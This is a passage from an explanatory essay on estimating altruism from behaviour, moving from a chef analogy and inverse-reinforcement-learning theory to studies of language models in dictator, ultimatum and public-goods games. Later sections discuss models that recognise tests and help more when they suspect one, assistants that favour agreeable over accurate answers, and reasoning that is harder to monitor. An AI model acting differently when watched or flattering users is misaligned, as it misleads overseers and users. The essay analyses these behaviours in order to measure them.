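| Thinks the tomato is worth 1 to him when it is worth 2 | Passes 69% of the time | λ = 0.5 |
| Thinks it is worth 1 to him when it sets him back by 1 | Passes 69% of the time | λ = −1 |
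| Can't see whether he needs it (it is worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise) | Passes 69% of the time in both cases | λ = 0, and she likes passing |
| Drops half the tomatoes she tries to pass, and doesn't expect to | Delivers a tomato worth 1 to him 34.5% of the time | λ = −0.44 |

The second chef is like someone who keeps salting a colleague's soup when he can't stand salt. She cares about him, but she looks spiteful.

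The third chef can't tell when her colleague needs help, so she helps equally often whether he needs it or not. The earlier test worked well by comparing how often a chef helps in these two cases, but it fails here. To the observer, she looks exactly like a chef who doesn't care and simply enjoys passing tomatoes.

The clumsy chef's observer made the mistake of counting the tomatoes that arrived. If she had counted attempts, she would have recorded 69% and found the right λ. But counting attempts isn't enough when the chef knows that she drops half the tomatoes. That chef is in the same position as the earlier one who was only half sure that her colleague needed a tomato, and an observer who ignores the dropping will again report λ = 0.5. A beginner's skill also changes from week to week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to infer the reward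 function of an agent that is still learning, whereas related work had aimed only to assist such an agent.

Even when the colleague's gain varies, some false beliefs distort the observer's estimate of λ, while others don't. If the chef always underestimates his gain by 1, her log-odds of helping still rise by βλ for each extra unit of gain, so the observer gets λ right but mistakes her error for a dislike of passing. If she always believes he gains half of what he really does, her log-odds rise half as fast, exactly as they would if she cared half as much. No set of choices can distinguish these two explanations, so the observer needs separate evidence of what the chef believes.

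### What the record leaves out

Sometimes the chef knows more than the observer. Suppose her colleague calls for a tomato half the time, and she passes one whenever he calls and never otherwise. On a silent video, she seems to pass tomatoes at random, half the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists often treat choices that look random as definite choices based partly on information the observer lacks.

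In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) turn this into a check on the data by looking for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. The check is intended for settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may have noticed something that is missing from the patient's record. If a small addition, such as a colleague's shout, would make the chef's behaviour sensible, the observer should look for it before blaming the chef's motives. The check assumes that the expert was close to optimal, so it can't test that assumption.

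Inattention causes a related problem, because a chef may have information and not use it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method for learning from two sets of demonstrations in which people attended to different features of a task. The method gives each set its own choice precisions but assumes one reward function for both. An observer could do the same for a busy shift and a quiet one. If the chef appears to give her colleague half as much weight on the busy shift, her λ may be the same on both shifts, and she may notice only half as much when she is rushed. But she may miss things even on the quiet shift, so the higher estimate could still be too low.

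The observer can also be wrong about which options the chef had. Suppose the chef takes (9, 0) and the observer believes that (10, 8) was available. The choice looks spiteful, but an altruist would have made it too if the only real alternative was (8, 0). Skalse and Abate report that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found such errors to be catastrophic in some cases.

### How large the errors can be

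An agent with false beliefs plans for a kitchen that works differently from the real one. This is mathematically the same as the observer using the wrong transition probabilities, and Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe beliefs in this way. Theorems about wrong transition probabilities therefore also apply to false beliefs.

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate ask which errors still allow an observer to rank all policies as the agent would. If the observer assumes the logit rule, the correct ranking is guaranteed despite a wrong β, but not despite any other error. If the observer assumes perfect behaviour, any error can make the ranking wrong. When the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, none of the standard rules guarantees that the observer will identify even the best policy.

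Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measure how wrong the inferred reward function can be. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, she can't guarantee that her estimate is less than 0.5 from the true reward function, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

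The proof for the discount factor uses potential shaping. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9. She then can't distinguish a chef who gets 1 for cooking a tomato from one who gets 90 for picking it up and −99 for cooking it, with matching penalties for holding it or putting it back. Picking up a tomato and cooking it on the next step is worth 0.9 under both sets of rewards. If γ is really 0.91, this plan is worth 0.91 under the first set and −0.09 under the second, so a chef with the second set would leave the tomato alone. The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the rewards must be to produce this difference in behaviour, but large enough rewards always exist.

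Small errors in the estimated policy can cause even larger mistakes in the inferred rewards. If passing a tomato is worth 0.01 to one chef and −0.01 to another, at β = 1 they pass 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, so they behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying, since few agents care so little about everything. But they prove that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't remove the problem, because the rewards can consist mostly of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, plus a tiny preference in either direction.

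These are worst cases, and an observer can exclude many of them. Rewards of 90 and −99 are impossible if she knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Villin and Dimitrakakis assumed. Skalse and Abate agree that such limits may help if the true reward satisfies them. The error in λ itself is often modest. In the earlier example where a colleague benefits one step later, behaviour depends on γλ, so an observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 when it is 0.91 gets λ wrong by about 1%.

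Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the agent. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is obscure and that another, a unique best-fitting reward, usually fails. The second objection matters here because several rewards usually fit a single group's behaviour equally well.

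A wrong β does less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a rescaling of the reward and bounds the value an agent would lose by acting on the rescaled reward. The bound grows with the square of the error, so it is 25 times smaller for a 10% error than for a 50% error.

Practical success with IRL doesn't show that it has identified an agent's motives. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that applied IRL to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%, but finding good routes doesn't require knowing the drivers' true rewards.

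### Learning the mistakes along with the rewards

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They simulated agents moving around a small grid. Some were overconfident about where a step would take them, some were too cautious, some could see only nearby rewards, and some gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward. A neural network learned how the agents turned rewards into actions, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards.

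Shah and colleagues tried two ways of training a neural network to learn how agents plan. In one, the network first trained on tasks with known rewards. In the other, it learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes inferred rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact one reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

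An observer of altruism can measure the chef's beliefs directly. Suppose the observer pays the chef to estimate what a tomato is worth to her colleague, and the chef says 1. Since the chef values passing the tomato at 0.8 after losing 0.2, the observer infers λ = 1 rather than 0.5. This estimate depends on how accurately the belief is measured. If the chef's real belief could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, λ could be between 0.83 and 1.25.

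An agent's mistake may even help an observer who understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from its behaviour which one that is. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, a chef who overestimates her chance of rescuing a colleague's burnt soup may reveal her concern for him by trying. A realist with the same concern wouldn't try, because she would know it was hopeless.

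### Signs of a wrong model

λ shouldn't depend on how hard it is to help, once the observer has counted the effort as part of the cost. The clumsy chef looked mildly spiteful when she had to carry tomatoes across the kitchen. If she can slide them along the counter without dropping any, the estimate rises from −0.44 to 1, which points to skill. The observer can confirm this by watching the chef cook for herself. If she drops half of her own tomatoes too, ill will towards her colleague is an unlikely explanation.

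Another test is to give the agent information. If the observer tells the first chef in the table that the tomato is worth 2 to her colleague, passing becomes worth 1.8 to her and she does it 86% of the time. A chef who knew this all along and had λ = 0.5 would stay at 69%. With 100 occasions before and 100 after, the rise from 69% to 86% is almost three times its standard error. A rise doesn't prove that the chef was innocently mistaken, since the dictators who declined to look at the payoffs also chose more generously when they couldn't avoid seeing them. It helps to check whether she had a free chance to find out earlier and didn't take it.

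The observer should also repeat the estimate with different values of β. Suppose she knows the payoffs but has recorded the chef in only one situation, with a loss of 0.2, a gain of 1 and a passing rate of 69%. She will estimate λ at 1.8 if she assumes β = 0.5, at 1 if β = 1 and at 0.6 if β = 2. Such a spread means that the estimate depends too much on her assumption about the chef's reliability and too little on the data, so she needs to vary the chef's loss from helping. All three estimates are above 0.2, so if the chef is competent and has no special liking for passing tomatoes, the observer can at least say that the chef cares about the recipient.

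## Inferring altruism in language-model agents

Developers turn a language model, a program that produces text, into an agent by letting its text trigger actions such as sending a message or moving money. Researchers have given these models many of the games that economists give to students. Mei and colleagues published an early comparison of chatbots with humans in 2024, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, and others have since reused their human data. Studies of newer models disagree about how much weight a model gives to others' payoffs, partly because that weight changes with the task and the prompt.

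### Estimates from allocation games

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied ten models that anyone can download, including Gemma 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2, Mistral Small 3.2 and two versions of Llama 4. In dictator-style games, most models split the money about equally. The researchers fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to these choices and estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than human experiments typically find.

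*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer in the ultimatum game, which implies almost no dislike of being behind. Gemma's estimated dislike of being ahead was b = 0.54. These values correspond to λ ≈ 1.2 when ahead and about zero when behind. Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis found the opposite order in people, who dislike being behind more than being ahead.

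The size of b is less certain than its sign. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, anyone with b above 0.5 who makes no mistakes splits a fixed sum equally, so an observer who sees equal splits can't tell 0.54 from 0.9 without assuming something about mistakes. Some of b may also be altruism, an overlap that Stanley and colleagues warn about.

In the ultimatum game, some models offer more than half of the money. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a University of Chicago research brief on the game, calls this pattern "altruistic mode". Aversion to inequality can't explain it, and a proposer who only feared rejection would have little reason to offer more than half. The model may have a λ above 1, but it may also place no value on its own money. Its dollars are usually just numbers in a prompt, unlike the $10 that a student could have spent. If those dollars are worth nothing to the model,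 even a slight liking for generous answers would make it give everything away, so the observer can't estimate λ from its offer.

The results also vary between games. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave more than people did in the dictator game. In the public goods game, where each player can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, DeepSeek contributed more than people did but Qwen contributed less. An observer who had seen Qwen play only the dictator game would have expected it to contribute more than people did.

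Wording also affects what models choose. When Cook and colleagues presented the allocation as a currency exchange, the models' choices shifted towards self-interest. This may be evidence against a fixed λ, since the payoffs hadn't changed, or the new wording may have obscured the fact that somebody else receives the money, in which case an altruist would also keep more. The observer should therefore check that the model can still identify who gets what. She should also be careful about using a model to write the alternative wordings. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), also about dictator games, warns that minor changes in phrasing can significantly change a model's output, and doubts that wordings generated by another model are neutral.

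Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models with different sums of money. The models differed substantially, and only five behaved strategically. If λ is constant and a model follows the logit rule, multiplying every payoff by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100, so the model should choose its preferred option more reliably but still prefer the same option. If a model switches from giving half of $10 to giving a tenth of $1,000, either λ isn't constant or something else is affecting its choices.

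### Different answers from questionnaires and games

The most detailed estimates come from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 sets of one-off choices, some of them adapted from the SVO Slider Measure and from Bruhin and colleagues' experiment. The same models also played three games of up to five rounds: a public goods game, a game in which players pay to avoid a shared loss, and one in which they draw on a shared resource that can run out. Abels and colleagues used one utility function throughout:

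$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\Bigl\{\theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\Bigr\}.$$

Here X is the model's payoff, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental outcome, such as the state of the shared resource. The weight $\theta_m$ is for money, $\theta_{eq}$ for equality and $\theta_{env}$ for the environment, and their sizes add up to one. The share of the money weight that goes to the partner is $\theta_a$. If inequality doesn't matter to the model, the altruism weight is

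$$\lambda = \frac{\theta_a}{1-\theta_a}.$$

Because $\theta_a$ lies between 0 and 1, this part of the function can't represent hostility. A model's preference for harming its partner could appear only as a preference for inequality.

The method also allows for a model that chooses imprecisely, discounts later rounds, sometimes looks only one step ahead, tends to repeat its last action, or occasionally picks at random. Abels and colleagues estimated these tendencies together with the preferences, because a low contribution could come from either. They admit that different combinations of tendencies and preferences might still explain the same behaviour.

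When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, all three models had $\theta_a$ of about 0.5 in the one-off choices, so λ was about 1, but $\theta_a$ was close to zero in all three games. Suppose that each token a model contributes to the public good returns 0.5 to the model, a net loss of 0.5, and gives its partner 0.8. With λ = 1, as in the one-off choices, each contributed token raises the model's utility by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the model should contribute everything. With λ = 0, approximately the estimate from the games, it should contribute nothing.

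In the final round there is nothing left to plan for, yet the models still earned more for themselves than the estimates from the one-off choices predicted, so poor planning doesn't explain the gap. The models also didn't have to guess what their partner would do, because the partner was a script and the prompt disclosed its rule. In the games, a model has to weigh money, equality and the environment at once, which may lead it to give less weight to others. The one-off choices may also resemble published questionnaires closely enough to prompt a textbook answer. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing aims separately from the way the task presents them, which would test whether the competing aims contribute to the gap.

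Abels and colleagues fitted their model to one game and used the estimates, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, the predictions were correct at least as often as those of a benchmark that was given the priorities in the prompt and assumed perfect play. To predict how a language model will treat other agents, an observer should therefore estimate λ from interactions like those the model will face, rather than from a questionnaire designed for people.

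### What the prompt contributes

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value. The average $\theta_a$ in the games was 0.05 when the instructions put all the monetary weight on the model's own payoff, and 0.93 when they put it all on the partner's. Changing a few sentences of the instructions therefore moved λ from about 0.05 to about 13.

The models followed other instructions less consistently. When the prompt told them to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the game about avoiding a shared loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Each set of instructions had only one wording, so other phrasings might have given different results.

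Cook and colleagues found that personas had a more limited effect, probably because their personas described an agent's demographic or social characteristics, while those of Abels and colleagues specified what the agent should value.

An estimate of λ therefore describes a model together with its prompt. If a company's prompt tells its purchasing agent to consider suppliers' interests, an observer who finds λ = 0.5 may have measured the effect of that instruction. She can use the estimate to predict how the agent will behave under the same prompt, but she can't assume that the agent will still care about suppliers after the company rewrites the prompt. She should estimate λ with and without the instruction if she can.

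### What models say about themselves

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, concludes that models systematically overestimate their altruism, so asking them about it is much quicker than studying their behaviour but may be misleading. Andric tested 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models rated themselves on 15 statements and then made 17 choices between helping themselves and helping others. Their average self-rating was 77.5% of the maximum, and they chose to help others 65.6% of the time.

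This conclusion is too strong, because the two percentages measure different things. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction that the model will help in 77.5% of situations. If Andric had used scenarios where helping required smaller sacrifices, the gap might have disappeared. A better test is whether models with higher self-ratings helped more often. The correlation was 0.36, but with only 24 models the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.66, so self-ratings may predict behaviour moderately well or not at all.

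The choices are also an odd measure of altruism. Andric asked each model to advise a friend, for example on whether to keep $100 or donate it, so the model was recommending that somebody else make a sacrifice. In a pilot with a third, balanced option, every model chose it every time. Removing that option revealed differences between the models by forcing them to choose between two extremes.

### Utilities from pairwise choices

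Another approach is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a utility function that explains the answers. Mazeika and colleagues do this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and argue that models are developing value systems that nobody deliberately programmed.

An agent can choose coherently without being altruistic, as Andreoni and Miller's selfish students did. Its choices may also be less stable than a fitted utility function suggests. Abels and colleagues cite several studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the way the researchers asked or the persona in the prompt.

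The observer can correct for the order of the options by testing both orders and averaging the log-odds. Suppose a model chooses to save a stranger's money over its own 80% of the time when that option comes first, but 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Their average is 0.69, which corresponds to choosing the stranger 67% of the time. Listing the generous option first adds 0.69 to this average, and listing it second subtracts the same amount. An observer who always listed it first would therefore measure a preference twice as strong. Changes caused by a persona are harder to average away, since no persona is obviously neutral.

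*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on joint work with Yujun Zhou, asks whether these preferences motivate a model to do anything. The researchers first used pairwise choices to learn which outcomes each of seven models preferred. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving 60 giant pandas. A panel of three other models judged the texts.

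No model reliably wrote better for the outcomes it had ranked high, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. The models were able to write better, since telling them to try harder improved their writing. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the text, such as vocabulary. When the models were told to try harder, 88% of these features moved in the direction the judges preferred, compared with 53% for a highly ranked outcome, which is about what we would expect by chance.

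This is good evidence that a model's stated preferences may reveal little about what it will work for. It doesn't show that the models had no concern for others. They may not have connected the quality of a bike-lane essay with the survival of pandas, or they may change their effort only when instructed to. Models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research, so they could take the outcome into account. But the researchers think training had probably taught them to react to such cases.

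### Recovering a reward from a model's text

IRL has also reached language models, mostly as a way of finding out what training taught them. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, worked with two very small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.
2. Give the same prompts to the original model and the trained one, and pair up their replies.
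3. Turn each reply into a list of numbers taken from inside the model.
4. Find weights on those numbers that give the trained model's replies higher scores than the original's.

The weighted sum is the recovered reward, which correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or harmless for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But many other rewards did about equally well. Among eight good ones for the smaller model, some mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues note that limits on the rewards would reduce this ambiguity, as they did in Villin and Dimitrakakis's random games. However, they see the variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits her purpose. This is reasonable for someone who wants to train another model, but an observer who wants to know what the first model was pursuing can't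 choose a reward by preference.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep the ambiguity visible by estimating a posterior over the weights θ. For a reply $o^+$ from the trained model and $o^-$ from the original, they assume

$$P(o^+ \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\bigr)},$$

where φ turns a reply into numbers and α is a fixed choice precision. This is the logit rule for two options. They divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

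They tested the method on models of up to eight billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B. The posterior for Llama-3.2-1B narrowed in every round. When they trained the original model on the reward recovered after two or more rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. Training on the reward from the first round was harmful, because the model learned to score well by producing broken, evasive text.

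A narrow posterior can still be misleading. Bou and colleagues report that five rounds gave a far narrower posterior than a single round, with similar accuracy. With exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same data into rounds doesn't change the final posterior. If the single round used all the pairs, the extra narrowing must have come from their approximation, and the observer shouldn't treat it as extra evidence.

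Neither method can detect altruism as it stands, because the recovered reward depends only on the text of the reply, not on who reads it or how much they benefit. In the λ model, all of the reward is w, the agent's liking for the act. To estimate λ, an observer would need to add the reader's gain as a separate feature and collect cases where a reply that sounds helpful does the reader no good. She would also need the model as it was before training, which outsiders often don't have.

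### Trained helpfulness and recognised tests

Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, so a model may help without being altruistic, like the chef who likes passing tomatoes. Varying how much the recipient gains would show whether the model helps regardless of need. But people also approve of giving more help to those who need it more, and a model that has learned to do this would pass the test whether or not it is altruistic.

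We can distinguish the two explanations when the answer that would please the user differs from the one that would benefit her. Suppose a user proudly describes a business plan with a fatal flaw. A model that gives weight to her welfare should point out the flaw, while one that has learned to please should praise the plan. Cook and colleagues cite a study in which five leading AI assistants consistently tended towards agreeable answers, even when these were less accurate. This suggests a learned habit of pleasing, although an assistant that gives weight to the user's welfare might also answer this way if it misjudged what is good for her.

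Models may also recognise a test. Cook and colleagues found that recent models' written reasoning often referred to game theory and behavioural economics when a task resembled a well-known experiment. Such a model may answer by recalling what people do in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues didn't try to measure how much this affected their results. They describe two remedies from earlier work: using situations the model is unlikely to have seen, and telling it openly how the experiment works.

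Models don't always recognize that a scenario is fake. When a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could tell the competition wasn't real, one of the researchers replied that the models' reasoning showed belief in it much more often than suspicion. Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, made that assessment, and a model could be suspicious without writing it down.

Even if a model recognises only some tests, the estimate of λ can be badly distorted. Suppose a model helps 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 40% of the time otherwise, and it recognises eight tests in ten. The observer records help 80% of the time. If helping lowers the model's own payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, with β = 1 and no liking for the act, she estimates λ at 1.2. In ordinary use, where the model sees no test, it behaves as if λ were 0.3. This may happen because the model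 has learned what a good answer to a fairness question looks like, even if it isn't deliberately imitating an altruist.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the observer something like a record of the chef's thoughts. This record can reveal mistakes that would otherwise bias the estimate of λ. If a model writes that its colleague already has a tomato when he doesn't, the observer knows that it failed to help because of a false belief. The model may also write that it expects a favour in return or suspects that the situation is a test.

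The kind reasons a model writes in its reasoning are weak evidence that it cares about the user, because the training that taught it to give kind answers may also have taught it to write kind reasons. Suppose a model that cares about the user mentions the user's welfare in its reasoning 90% of the time, and one that helps out of habit does so 80% of the time. If an observer thinks the two are equally likely, a mention raises the probability of concern only from 50% to 53%. Reasoning that doesn't mention the user's welfare is stronger evidence, and lowers the probability to 33%.

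She can also test whether a stated reason affects the choice by deleting the sentence about the user's welfare and having the model continue from the edited text many times. If the model helps as often as before, that sentence probably wasn't necessary for the decision, though the user's welfare may have influenced the decision without being mentioned in the text.

Both checks need reasoning that people can read and that affects what the model does. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If that trend continues, observers will have to rely more on behaviour.

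### Rerunning the same moment

An observer can return a language model to exactly the same state and change one thing, which is an advantage over studying a human subject. A chef who has already passed a tomato remembers doing so, may be tired and may have guessed what the observer is studying, whereas a model that starts again from the same text has no memory of the previous run.

Suppose a language model controls the kitchen robot, and the observer restarts it 1,000 times from the moment when it is holding a tomato. It passes the tomato 73% of the time. She then adds a line saying that the colleague has gone home and restarts it another 1,000 times. It leaves the tomato at his place 70% of the time, so the log-odds fall by only 0.15. If β = 1 and the tomato would have been worth 2 to him, λ is about 0.07, with a standard error of 0.05. Nearly all of the robot's helpfulness is habit, or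 at least doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits.

Adding any sentence to the prompt might affect the model, so the observer should compare the added line with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as one saying that the delivery driver has gone home. She also needs many different starting points, because a thousand runs from one starting point give a precise answer about that point alone. Abels and colleagues combined repeated runs with varied starting points by running 100 situations ten times each and another 400 once each.

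She can change the partner in the same way. Some of Abels and colleagues' scripted partners always took the same action, some copied the model's last action and some conserved the shared resource. This differs greatly from Villin and Dimitrakakis's method, which requires rotating several models through different groups. Abels and colleagues note that research on models in strategic settings often describes their behaviour without estimating the preferences behind it, and that their own method remains untested with partners who adapt.

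Rotating models through groups should be easier than rotating chefs. The observer can tell each model what the others gain, start every pairing with no shared history and use instructions to set a partner's priorities. But she should avoid pairing a model only with copies of itself. A selfish model may cooperate with its copy because it expects the copy to reason the same way and cooperate too, which would look to the observer like concern for its partner.
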